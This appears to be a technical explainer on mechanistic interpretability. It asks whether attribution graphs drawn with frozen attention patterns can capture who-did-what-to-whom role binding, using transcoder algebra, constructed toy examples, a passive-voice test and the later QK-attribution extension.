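# Whether attribution graphs recover role bindings when attention patterns are frozen

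## Attribution graphs, frozen attention and role binding

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produced one output. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" make a simple test for these graphs, because they contain the same words and differ only in who bites whom. A list of the words that influenced the output could be the same for both. A graph that distinguishes the sentences must contain something that depends on each noun's role. This might be a node that is active when the dog bites and inactive when the man does, or a connection from "dog" to the answer that changes strength when the nouns swap places.

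The test is hard because the standard method for drawing these graphs treats the attention on each prompt as fixed. Attention is the mechanism language models use to move information from one word to another. If a model works out who bit whom by attending to the right word, the graph may leave out that step. No published study seems to have drawn attribution graphs for a pair like this one, so an answer has to come from the algebra of the method and from experiments on related questions.

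### Inside a language model

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A transformer, the usual design, first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, its value at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have written so far. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a layer as two additions. The attention heads add their outputs first, and an MLP layer then reads the new total and adds its own output.

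An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small neural network that works on one position at a time. It can combine information already present at "bites", but it has no access to the vector at "dog".

Only attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head assigns positive weights that sum to one to that position and all earlier ones. These weights form the attention pattern. The head transforms the vectors at those positions and adds them up in proportion to the weights. The QK circuit (query–key) compares the vector at the reading position with the vector at each candidate position, and softmax turns the resulting scores into the attention pattern. A separate part of the head, the OV circuit (output–value), is a fixed linear map that determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

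In "dog bites man", the model cannot mark the dog as the biter at the word "dog", because each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the verb comes later. The vector at "dog" can at most reflect that a noun opened the sentence, which in English is a decent hint that the dog is the one acting. A firmer representation of the dog's role has to form at "bites" or later, after an attention head has combined information from the noun and the verb.

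Attribution graphs also need units that people can interpret. The neurons of an MLP layer are poor candidates because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. The common explanation is that models represent far more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers get around this by training a second, much wider network, called a sparse dictionary, in which only a few units are active on any input. Each unit is a feature, meaning a direction in the model's vector space, and a person can usually tell what it represents from the texts that activate it. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues looked up which tokens most directly excite one feature of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to Eastern European, mainly Polish, surnames.

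### Building the graph

Dunefsky and colleagues had already traced circuits through features of this type. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extended the approach in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their procedure has six steps.

(1) Train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that imitates an MLP layer: it receives the same input and tries to produce the same output, by way of features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a set of decoder vectors, which determine what it writes:

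- feature activation = JumpReLU(encoder vector · residual stream)
- imitated MLP output at a layer = sum of (activation × decoder vector for that layer), over all features at that layer and earlier ones

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training minimises the squared gap between imitated and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on average at a given token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which 235 were active on average.

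Letting features write to many layers shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the CLT collapsed all of them into first-layer features. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model builds up its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer, the CLT graph hides that process. Single-layer transcoders remain a workable alternative, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether the Qwen-3 models plan words ahead, uses them throughout.

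(2) The transcoder replaces the MLP layers, while the attention layers run as usual. The resulting "replacement model" uses features where the original uses neurons. It only approximates the original, and its errors compound from layer to layer.

(3) The researcher chooses one prompt and freezes what remains nonlinear. They run the original model on the prompt, record every attention pattern, and treat these patterns as constants from then on. They do the same with the normalization denominators. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size, so without freezing, the effect of any one component would depend on all the others.

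(4) The researcher adds the transcoder's errors back. At each layer and position, the error is the real MLP output minus the transcoder's output, stored as another constant. With these errors added, the local replacement model gives exactly the same activations and output as the original, but only on the chosen prompt. Each error becomes a node in the graph with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If the information about who bit whom were in an error node, the graph would show its effect on later features but not its meaning or origin.

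(5) Compute the edges. The graph has four kinds of node: the token vectors of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes, and the candidate next tokens (the output nodes, or logits). The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is a linear weight. The weight adds up every route by which the source's decoder vectors can reach the target's encoder vector, either straight along the residual stream or through the OV circuits of attention heads, each scaled by its frozen attention weight. In practice one backward pass through the model from a given target, the same operation that computes gradients in training, yields all of its incoming edges.

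By this definition, a feature's preactivation (its value before the threshold applies) is the sum of its incoming edges, plus a bias term if the implementation's encoder includes one. Suppose a "dog" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to some later feature, so it contributes an edge of 2. If the other incoming edges sum to 1.5 and the threshold is 3, the later feature activates at 3.5. Without the "dog" edge, it would stay at zero. The graph accounts for each active feature in this way, back to the tokens and the error nodes.

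(6) Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph, because even a short prompt can give millions of edges. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. With the resulting matrix called A, they add up the strength of paths of every length, A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. This gives each node a score for its total influence on the output. By default they keep the most influential nodes that together carry about 80% of the influence, and the edges that carry about 98% of what is left. This reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and the number of edges by a factor of about five hundred. The researcher then labels the surviving features by hand and often groups similar ones into a "supernode".

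In one example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" feed features that promote a D in the first of the remaining slots, features for "Analytics" feed features that promote an A in the next slot, and these converge on a feature for saying "DAG". The nodes represent order as well as content, so an A in the second slot is a different node from an A in the first. The edges from the words to the slots run through the OV circuits of attention heads, but the graph does not show how those heads came to attend to "Digital" and "Analytics".

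### Why the method freezes attention

That omission follows from step 3, and the reason for it is that no single number measures how much one feature contributed to an attention weight. The QK circuit multiplies the vector at the reading position by the vector at the position it might attend to. Both vectors are sums of many features, so the score is a sum over *pairs* of features, and what a "dog" feature contributes depends on which features are present at the other position. Softmax adds another dependence, because raising the weight on one word lowers the weight on all the others.

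With the patterns held constant, a head applies only a fixed linear map and a fixed set of weights. The transcoder replaces the MLP layers, which were the other large source of nonlinearity. The remaining connections between features are linear, so every contribution has a definite size and the contributions add up. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose open-source library *circuit-tracer* implements the procedure, stress that these edge weights are exact, whereas earlier gradient-based methods only estimated them. However, the weights are exact only for one feature's effect on another given the attention pattern, so they leave out any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends.

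Freezing attention patterns also lets researchers study separately how the model behaves given those patterns and why it has them. Ameisen and colleagues say they did only the first. Their graphs account for the information that flows between positions, "but not why the model moved that information". They selected case studies in which attention was not central, and they report other prompts on which leaving out the cause of the attention patterns made the graphs nearly useless.

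To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the edges predict. They freeze attention in these tests too, holding the patterns at their values from the undisturbed run. A successful test is therefore good evidence about the paths in the graph, but it doesn't show whether the suppressed features also affect attention. This gap matters for role binding because a feature for "the one who got bitten" might act mainly by attracting attention.

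Researchers still freeze attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does so for Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that processes images as well as text. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues list frozen attention first among the limitations they hope to remove.

Frozen attention patterns can still differ between prompts, because the researcher records them afresh for each one. Each prompt therefore has its own local replacement model with its own constants, much as a curve has a different tangent line at each point. Take the prompts "The dog bit the man. The victim was the" and "The man bit the dog. The victim was the". Suppose a head at the final position puts a weight of 0.8 on "man" and 0.1 on "dog" in the first prompt, and the reverse in the second. Other things being equal, the edge from the "man" features to the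 output "man" is then eight times as large in the first graph as in the second. The frozen weights can differ between the two graphs in this way because the roles differ.

### Role binding and three grades of recovery

In linguistics, semantic roles are the parts that participants play in an event. *Predicate-Argument Structure Divergences in Chinese and English Parallel Sentences and their Impact* (2025) reproduces definitions from VerbAtlas, a catalogue of verbs and their roles. The agent initiates an event and carries it out intentionally or consciously. The patient undergoes the event and changes as a result, for example in state or location. Role binding assigns particular entities to these roles. In "dog bites man", the dog is the agent and the man is the patient. A model that represents a dog, a man and biting, but not who bit whom, has not bound the roles.

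Passive sentences are a useful control because role binding is easy to confuse with word order. "The man was bitten by the dog" has the same roles as "the dog bit the man", but the man comes first and is the grammatical subject. A graph element that tracks the agent should be the same in both sentences and should change when the entities swap roles, as in "the man bit the dog". An element that tracks the first noun also changes with that swap, so the swap alone cannot distinguish the two. Comparing the active and passive versions does distinguish them, because the element that tracks the first noun switches from the dog to the man although the roles stay the same.

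Whether a frozen-attention graph recovers role binding depends on how strict the definition of "recover" is. There are at least three levels of strictness, and the answer may well be yes at one level and no at another.

The least demanding is to *distinguish*, which requires only that the graphs for two role-swapped prompts differ. In the example above, one graph has a strong edge from "man" to the output "man", and the other has a strong edge from "dog" to the output "dog". This test is easy to meet because the two prompts have different correct answers, so the outputs alone are enough to tell them apart. A fairer comparison traces the same quantity in both graphs. Hanna and colleagues' library can start from the difference between two outputs, such as the score for "man" minus the score for "dog". The standard procedure starts from all the likely outputs, weighted by their probabilities.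 *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares pairs of graphs to locate edited facts in a model, instead starts from a single output token at unit weight. Each node's score is then its share of the attribution to that token, which makes scores comparable between graphs. Pruning also needs care, since a node just above the cut-off in one graph can fall just below it in the other without any meaningful change.

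To *represent* the binding, a graph needs a node or edge that shows who fills which role, such as a feature for "the one who got bitten" that is active at "man" in the first prompt and at "dog" in the second. Some features are somewhat sensitive to structure. Hanna and colleagues show one that appears to fire at the end of plural noun subjects, but subject is a grammatical category, not a role like agent or patient. People also have to judge what a feature represents, and they can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, where they could check each feature against every possible problem, they found that a feature they had thought represented any sum ending in 5 actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Similarly, a feature that looks like "agent" on a handful of active sentences could just as easily be "first noun", and the passive control is meant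 to tell the two apart.

The most demanding grade is to *explain* why the model assigned a role to an entity or later selected that entity. A graph can explain the assignment without explaining the selection. Suppose the graph of the first prompt contains the feature for "the one who got bitten" at the word "man". Incoming edges from features for "bit", which an attention head carried over from the verb, would partly explain the assignment. At the end of the prompt, the model still has to pick the man over the dog. If a head does this by matching the word "victim" against the feature at "man", the match takes place in the QK circuit. The graph then contains a strong edge from "man" to the output but no edge for the match that produced it.

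## What a frozen-attention graph can carry

Freezing attention removes one term from a derivative, so the graph lacks the match between "victim" and the feature at "man". Writing out that term shows where role information can and cannot enter a graph.

### The term that freezing drops

Write attn(q, k) for the weight with which a head at position q attends to position k, and x(k) for the residual stream at k. The head's output at q is

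- output(q) = Σₖ attn(q, k) × OV x(k)

where the sum runs over q and all earlier positions. A small change in the residual stream alters this output by

- Σₖ attn(q, k) × OV (change in x(k)) + Σₖ (change in attn(q, k)) × OV x(k)

*Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) calls the sum with the changed vectors the value path and the sum with the changed weights the weight path. If "cat" replaces "dog" in a prompt, the head copies something different from that position, which is an effect along the value path. If a change at "dog" makes the head attend to "man" instead, the head copies the same things in different proportions, an effect along the weight path. A frozen-attention graph keeps the value path and drops the weight path. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) makes the same approximation for a different purpose and states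 that it is exact only when the attention weights do not change with the input.

The weight path runs through the attention scores, each of which compares a query at the reading position with a key at a candidate position. A token can therefore affect attention by changing the query when it is the reading position and by changing a key when it is a candidate. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives a separate term for each effect. In "The dog bit the man. The victim was the", information from "victim" acts through the query at the final position, while anything that marks the man as the one bitten acts through the key at "man".

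How much a score matters depends on what the head could copy from each position. Let c(k) be the amount that position k would add to some target, such as the output "man", if the head gave it all its attention. The head's actual contribution is the average of these amounts, weighted by attention. The softmax derivative in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) then leads to a simple rule:

- effect of a small rise in the score of position j = attn(q, j) × (c(j) − weighted average of c)

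If a head would contribute the same amount to the target whichever position it attended to, its attention pattern makes no difference to the target, and freezing the pattern loses nothing. In a question about roles, however, "dog" and "man" push the model towards different answers, so the head's effect on the answer depends almost entirely on which word it attends to.

The edges still add up to the target's true value, so a missing cause leaves no gap in the sum. The usual completeness scores measure how much influence passes through features rather than error nodes, so a graph could score perfectly and still omit the reason a head attended to "man".

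Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that treating attention weights as fixed prevents them from seeing how features contribute to QK composition, in which the output of one layer affects where a later head attends. They argue that knowing what information the OV circuit moves is already very useful. That is reasonable for many prompts but less reassuring for role binding, where the whole question may be which of two nouns the information comes from.

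### Where a role can appear

Take a source feature *s* at position k and a target feature *t* at a later position q, with one attention layer between them. Leaving out the normalization constants, the edge is

- A(s→t) = a(s) × Σₕ attnₕ(q, k) × (encoder of t · OVₕ · decoder of s)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and the sum runs over the attention heads *h*. If both features are at the same position, the residual stream adds a direct term with no attention weight in it. With several layers in between, Ameisen and colleagues sum over every possible path, and each head on a path multiplies the effect by its attention weight and its OV map.

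The encoders, decoders and OV maps are the same for every prompt. If two role-swapped prompts give different edges between the same two features, the difference must come from the source feature's activation or the frozen constants. The normalization constants only rescale the whole vector at a position, so they cannot favour one noun over another within it. The attention weights are therefore the only frozen constants that can depend on role.

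A role can appear in the active features, such as a feature for "the one who got bitten", or in the frozen attention weights. If it appears only in the attention weights, the researcher can see that the model chose the man but not that it chose him as the victim. The edge would look the same if the model had picked the most recent noun.

A role can also end up in an error node, where it can't be interpreted. Sometimes a large amount of information could be hidden this way. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. When the target feature was in the part that processes the image, error nodes carried 30% of its input-dependent value after pruning, and features carried 46%. When the target feature was in the part that processes the text, features carried 84%.

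A role can affect the model's answer without appearing in the graph. Suppose the OV circuit of an early head copies a marker meaning "attacker" onto a noun, and the QK circuit of a later head uses that marker to determine where the head attends, with no MLP layer involved. The graph has no node for the marker, because transcoder features and error nodes account only for MLP outputs and the marker comes from an attention head. It also has no edge for the marker's effect, because edges end at features or outputs and the marker affects an attention score. An MLP feature might also respond to the marker, which would put a node with the right label in the graph, but that node need not contribute to the answer.

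Ameisen and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their acronym example, where the word "National" has very little influence on the answer "DAG" in the graph. They hypothesize that the word contributes mainly by affecting attention patterns, but they did not confirm this. In a frozen-attention graph, a word that acts only on attention looks the same as a word that does nothing.

### Why the first noun's role comes later

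The causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later tokens, so the vector at "dog" cannot reflect a later verb. "The dog bit the man" and "The dog was bitten by the man" therefore have identical activations at "dog" in every layer, although the dog is the agent in the first sentence and the patient in the second.

Before pruning, the graphs also have the same nodes at "dog" and the same edges into those nodes. Only edges from "dog" to later positions can differ.

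The model could encode the dog's role at the verb or the full stop, in a feature that means "the agent is the dog". Or it could work out which noun to attend to only when the role is needed. At the end of "The dog bit the man. The attacker was the", a query that combines "attacker" with "active verb" could match a marker for "first noun". After the passive sentence, a query that combines "attacker" with "passive verb" could match a marker for "noun after *by*". The marker at "dog" would then be the same in both sentences, and the difference in role would come from the query.

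The second noun is different because it comes after the verb, so in both sentences the vector at "man" can reflect whether the man bit or was bitten. The same is true of any noun whose role is given earlier in the text, as in "Attacker: dog. Victim: man."

### Example A: role by selection

Example A is made up, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. It uses the prompt "Attacker: dog. Victim: man. The attacker was the". Each role comes before its noun, so the nouns can carry role features under the causal mask.

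(1) At "dog", a "dog" feature and an agent feature are active. At "man", a "man" feature and a patient feature are active. All four features have an activation of 1.

(2) A head at the final position compares its query with the two nouns and ignores all other positions. The agent feature adds 4 to a noun's score, while the patient feature and the noun features add 0.

(3) Softmax turns these scores into attention weights. "Dog" gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 0.982 and "man" gets 0.018.

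(4) The head's OV circuit copies the noun's identity to the output with a gain of 5 but doesn't copy the role features. The edge from the "dog" feature to the output "dog" is 5 × 0.982 = 4.91, and the edge from the "man" feature to the output "man" is 5 × 0.018 = 0.09.

The toy model answers "dog" by a margin of 4.82, which gives "dog" a probability of about 99% if no other words compete. The graph correctly traces this answer to the word "dog" in the input, but that is hardly informative. The agent feature determined the answer, but it affected only attention, so it has no outgoing edge in the graph. Its influence score is therefore zero, and pruning removes it.

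Swapping the two role features puts the agent feature at "man" and the patient feature at "dog", while the nouns stay where they are. The real toy model recalculates its attention, gives 0.982 to "man", and answers "man" by a margin of 4.82. The frozen version keeps the old attention weights and still answers "dog" by 4.82, so the graph wrongly predicts that the swap has no effect.

The standard validation test would miss the mistake. If a researcher suppresses the agent feature and holds attention at its original values, nothing changes, as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, such tests are almost bound to confirm a graph's direct edges and really test only the knock-on effects. In example A the agent feature has no knock-on effects under frozen attention, so the test cannot fail. A better test is to run the intervention twice, once with attention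 frozen and once with attention free to change. A large difference between the results means that the feature acts through attention.

Restoring the missing derivative helps only a little in example A. By the softmax rule, the margin between "dog" and "man" changes by 0.18 for each point of change in a noun's score. The exchange lowers the dog's score by 4 and raises the man's by 4, so the derivative predicts that the margin falls by about 1.4, from 4.82 to 3.41, but it actually falls by 9.64. A graph with the missing term restored would show the agent feature but would still predict the wrong answer after the exchange.

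The derivative is small because the head already gives almost all its attention to "dog", so a small change in the score hardly matters. *Echo* (2026) proves that, in general, the effect of small changes in the query shrinks towards zero as attention concentrates on one position. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) identifies another cause, which it calls attention self-repair. If the head attends to two positions that hold much the same information, lowering the score of one moves attention to the other, and the output barely changes. The derivative of the score can then be close to zero even though the attention weight itself has a large effect. Two mentions of the same dog in a prompt could cause this.

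A method that explains attention therefore has to do more than measure local slopes. It can make large interventions, or it can explain the scores before softmax. QK attribution takes the second approach by writing each score as a sum over pairs of features. In example A, it would attribute all 4 points of the dog's score to the agent feature.

### Example B: role by content

Example B, also constructed, compares "The dog bit the man." with "The man bit the dog." The causal mask allows the model to attend to both nouns and the verb from the full stop. Of the two heads operating there, head 1 gives 0.9 of its attention to the subject and 0.1 to the object, while head 2 does the reverse. Both copy the noun's identity with a gain of 2, but they write it in different directions of the residual stream, so a later feature can read from one head and ignore the other.

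Suppose two transcoder features each have a threshold of 1. The feature meaning "agent is dog" reads only from head 1, and the feature meaning "dog mentioned" reads from both heads. Their inputs from the word "dog" are as follows.

| Feature at the full stop | "The dog bit the man." | "The man bit the dog." |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is dog | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 (active) | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 (inactive) |
| Dog mentioned | 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 (active) | 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0 (active) |

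The "agent is dog" feature is a node in the graph of the first sentence but not the second, because the frozen attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 put it above its threshold only in the first prompt. Information about the role has moved from an attention pattern into a feature, which the graph can show.

Attribution graphs contain only active features by default, so a researcher who draws only the second graph could easily miss that "agent is dog" is absent. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts and looking at features that are active in at least one of them. They developed the idea for a different problem, but it suits role-swapped sentences well. Once researchers know the feature, they can trace it in both prompts. Mazur and colleagues trace a feature's value before its threshold is applied, which works even if the feature is inactive. In example B, this value would be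 1.8 for one sentence and 0.2 for the other.

The "dog mentioned" feature shows how a graph can lose a role that was present in the attention patterns. Its edge from "dog" is 2.0 in both sentences, because an edge adds up the contributions of all the heads. But head 1 supplies 1.8 of that total in the first sentence and only 0.2 in the second. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) recovers this kind of breakdown by blocking the gradient at one attention component at a time to measure how much of each edge passes through it. The breakdown is easier to read when few heads are involved. Across ten graphs, a version of GPT-2 trained further to have sparse attention needed 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary version to account for 90% of the attribution. Even with fewer heads, the researcher has to find out separately that head 1 tends to attend to subjects.

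Other ways of simplifying a graph can have the same effect. Mazur and colleagues merge a feature's nodes across all positions into one node and add up the edges. They warn that this can hide contributions that cancel out, and they keep a map of where each feature was active. In a role-swapped pair, merging would make a "dog" feature at the start of one sentence indistinguishable from the same feature at the end of the other. Grouping features by hand is also risky, because a supernode labelled "dog" that includes both "agent is dog" and "dog mentioned" would appear in the graphs of both sentences.

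Mazur and colleagues found a result similar to example B when they traced a feature for the colour red in the image-generating model. They used the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right" and a second prompt with the objects swapped. The pruned graph for the original prompt contained three features related to "left" and none of the three related to "right". The graph for the swapped prompt contained the three "right" features and none of the "left" ones. The location features in each graph therefore matched the red object's position, even though attention was frozen.

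This is encouraging but limited evidence. A separate text encoder, T5, processes the whole prompt before the traced part of the model begins, and the graph doesn't cover it. T5 may already have connected "red house" with "left", in which case the graph only shows the model passing on T5's binding. The bindings also involve locations rather than agent and patient roles, and the prompt states each location next to its object. The result shows that a frozen-attention graph can contain features that track which object goes with which property, but not that it can recover how a language model works out who bit whom.

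### The passive test

The feature labeled "agent is dog" in example B actually means "subject is dog". In "The man was bitten by the dog", the man is the subject and the dog is the agent. If head 1 still attends to the subject and head 2 to the noun after "by", the feature gets only 0.2 from "dog" and stays inactive.

Letting the feature respond to the verb as well would not repair it. Suppose an active verb adds *u* to the feature's input and a passive verb adds *v*. For the feature to represent the agent, its input must exceed the threshold of 1 both when the dog is the subject of an active verb (1.8 + *u*) and when it follows "by" after a passive verb (0.2 + *v*). These two inputs must therefore sum to more than 2, so *u* + *v* must be greater than 0. The input must also be at most 1 when the dog is the subject of a passive verb (1.8 + *v*) and when it is the object of an active one (0.2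 + *u*). Those two inputs must sum to at most 2, so *u* + *v* must be at most 0, which contradicts the first condition.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the same obstacle in addition problems and call it the parallelogram constraint. A single feature that adds separate inputs from two numbers cannot be active for every pair that sums to 5 and no others. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Features such as the one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" provide the intermediate step the model needs.

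A model could take a similar step for roles. One feature could respond to "dog is the subject" together with "active verb", and another to "dog follows *by*" together with "passive verb". For example, if an active verb adds 1 and the threshold is 2.5, the first feature is active at 1.8 + 1 = 2.8 and inactive in the other three cases. A later feature that reads from both would represent the agent in all four sentences. These are ordinary transcoder features, so the graph would show them and explain much of how the model assigned the role.

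The model could also solve the problem with attention. If the QK circuit of head 1 depends on the verb's form, the head can attend to the subject of an active verb and to the noun after "by" in a passive sentence. "Agent is dog" then gets 1.8 whenever the dog is the agent, and the feature passes the passive test. The graph looks simpler, with a single strong edge from "dog", but it explains less, because the head combines word order and verb form in its attention pattern, which the graph holds fixed.

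If a feature tracks the agent in both active and passive sentences, researchers can check its graph for intermediate features that combine the noun's position with the verb's form. If there are none, that step must have happened in attention or in the error nodes.

### How the examples score

The two examples perform differently on the three grades of recovery.

| Grade | Example A: role by selection | Example B: role by content |
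|---|---|---|
| Distinguish | Yes, through edge weights | Yes, through edge weights and active features |
| Represent | Only before pruning | Yes for subject; yes for agent if the feature passes the passive test |
| Explain the assignment | Partly, and only before pruning | Partly |
| Explain the selection | No | Possible |

In both examples, the graphs distinguish the roles even if the researcher traces the same quantity before and after the roles are swapped. In example A, that quantity could be the score for "dog" minus the score for "man". The "dog" feature contributes 4.91 to this difference when the dog is the attacker and 0.09 when the roles are swapped. In example B, the edge into "agent is dog" falls from 1.8 to 0.2 with the same swap.

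In example A, whether the graph represents the role depends on pruning. The full graph contains a node for the agent feature because the feature is active at "dog", but pruning removes that node. A researcher could find it by checking all the active features at "dog" before pruning, then trace its inputs back to the word "Attacker". If a head wrote the role as a marker that no MLP feature represents, even the full graph would have no node for it.

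Neither example's graph fully explains how the model assigned the roles. In example A, the full graph shows that information from "Attacker" reached "dog", but not why a head moved it there. In example B, the graph shows that "agent is dog" became active because head 1 copied enough from "dog", but not why head 1 gave 0.9 of its attention to the subject.

Examples A and B differ most in how one noun is selected over the other. Suppose the text of example B continues with "The attacker was the". The full stop holds both "agent is dog" and "patient is man". A head that attends to it copies both in fixed proportions, so its attention weight cannot separate them. An MLP feature at the final position can separate them by responding to "question about the attacker" together with "agent is dog". The graph would have edges from both of these to the feature, and from the feature to the output "dog".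 In example A, the selection happens entirely in the attention scores.

A trained model could well use both mechanisms. The 0.9 in example B most likely comes from a match between a query at the full stop and some marker on the subject, which is the type of selection in example A. A graph may therefore represent a role clearly but leave the match one step earlier unexplained. How much a frozen-attention graph recovers in practice depends on how often models turn roles into features before using them, and only intervention experiments and probing studies can settle that.

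## Published graphs before and after attention was explained

Some of the best evidence on what frozen-attention graphs miss comes from prompts that Anthropic researchers traced twice. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues graphed them with attention frozen. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) revisited several of them with a method that also explains attention patterns. None of the prompts is a question about who did what to whom, but several depend on how words relate to each other.

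Ameisen and colleagues focused on case studies in which attention was not the crux, and called their graphs "essentially useless" in many other cases. They published two such failures, one involving a repeated name and the other a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues revisited both.

### How the extension works

The extension adds QK attributions, which explain why a head attended to a position, and head loadings, which show how much each head contributed to an edge.

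QK attribution calculates each term in the sum over feature pairs that makes up an attention score before softmax. A sparse dictionary splits the two residual-stream vectors into features, plus a constant bias and an error. With *a* for a feature's activation, *f* for its direction and W for the head's combined query and key weights, the score is

- score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ W x(k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (fᵢᵀ W fⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

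where *i* runs over the features at the reading position q and *j* over those at the candidate position k. The researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the largest. There can be a lot to sort: with 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs.

In a made-up variant of example A, the prompt ends by asking for the attacker. At the final position, a feature for "asking about the attacker" has an activation of 2. At "dog", an agent feature has an activation of 1. If the head's weights give this pair of features a strength of 1.5, the pair adds 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 to the dog's attention score. The query-side bias adds 1 for any noun, so the dog scores 4 and the man scores 1. QK attribution traces 3 of the dog's 4 points to the agent feature, which had no outgoing edge in the frozen graph.

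To know what the head did with its attention, the researcher also needs its loading. For an edge from a feature *s* at position k to a feature *t* at position q in the next layer, the contribution of head *h* is

- a(s) × a(t) × (fₜᵀ OVₕ fₛ) × attnₕ(q, k)

The rest of the edge comes from the MLP layer and from the residual stream itself.

This formula works only if an edge crosses a single attention layer. Transcoder edges can cross many, even with cross-layer transcoders, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. In a model with 16 heads per layer, a route across five layers can pass through any one head in each layer or skip that layer's heads. That makes 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, combinations before counting the token positions along each route.

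Kamath and colleagues therefore looked for ways to place features after every attention layer, so that no edge could run through two heads in sequence. They tried multi-token transcoders, whose features travel between positions through a weighted mix of the model's heads, and dictionaries trained on the output of each attention layer. Both let reconstruction errors build up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), dictionaries that reconstruct the residual stream at each layer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had already tried the two rejected methods in *Progress on Attention* and found that neither shows on its own how an attention pattern forms.

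Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs. Unlike a transcoder, an SAE only describes the residual stream before and after the MLP, so the MLP in between stays nonlinear. They use gradients to assign credit across it, and they warn that the resulting edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

SAEs also have an advantage for role binding because they cover everything in the residual stream, including what attention heads have written there. If one head writes a marker for "attacker" and a later head reads it, the marker can have its own node, which it could not have in a transcoder graph. A difference between the March and July graphs can therefore come from the new dictionary as well as the explanation of attention.

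### An acronym that the frozen graph explained

The frozen graph did well on the acronym prompt, in which the research model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group". Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths from the words to the letters by reversing the sign of the features for one word at a time. Reversing a word's features weakened the features for its initial, and reversing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA". These results support the paths in the graph, with the usual limit that attention stayed fixed.

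This prompt resembles example B, because the graph represents order in its features. The graph doesn't show how each word came to fill its slot. Different heads may have copied from "Digital" and "Analytics", or the features at the two words may already have differed by position. Swapping the words in the title and comparing the head loadings would help distinguish these explanations.

Word order mattered in this prompt, and the graph with frozen attention patterns still explained most of the computation, so dependence on word order does not by itself make the method fail. It seems to have helped that the model turned word order into features before producing the answer.

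### A repeated name

The frozen graph was much less useful for the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph contains strong edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. These edges show that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was in the prompt, but nothing in the graph shows why a head attended to that word in particular.

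Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carries these edges, and that the heads' QK circuits seem to combine two heuristics, one favouring names in general and the other favouring the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The second heuristic depends on a feature at "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, they selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They then scaled the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only in the key inputs of those heads. Removing the feature stopped the copying completely, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

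Like the agent feature in example A, the aunt-or-uncle feature acts through attention scores, so a test with frozen attention would have missed its effect.

The experiment also shows that a test on too few heads could easily fail. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. So a researcher who disables one head in a role-swapped sentence and sees no change can't conclude that the head played no part.

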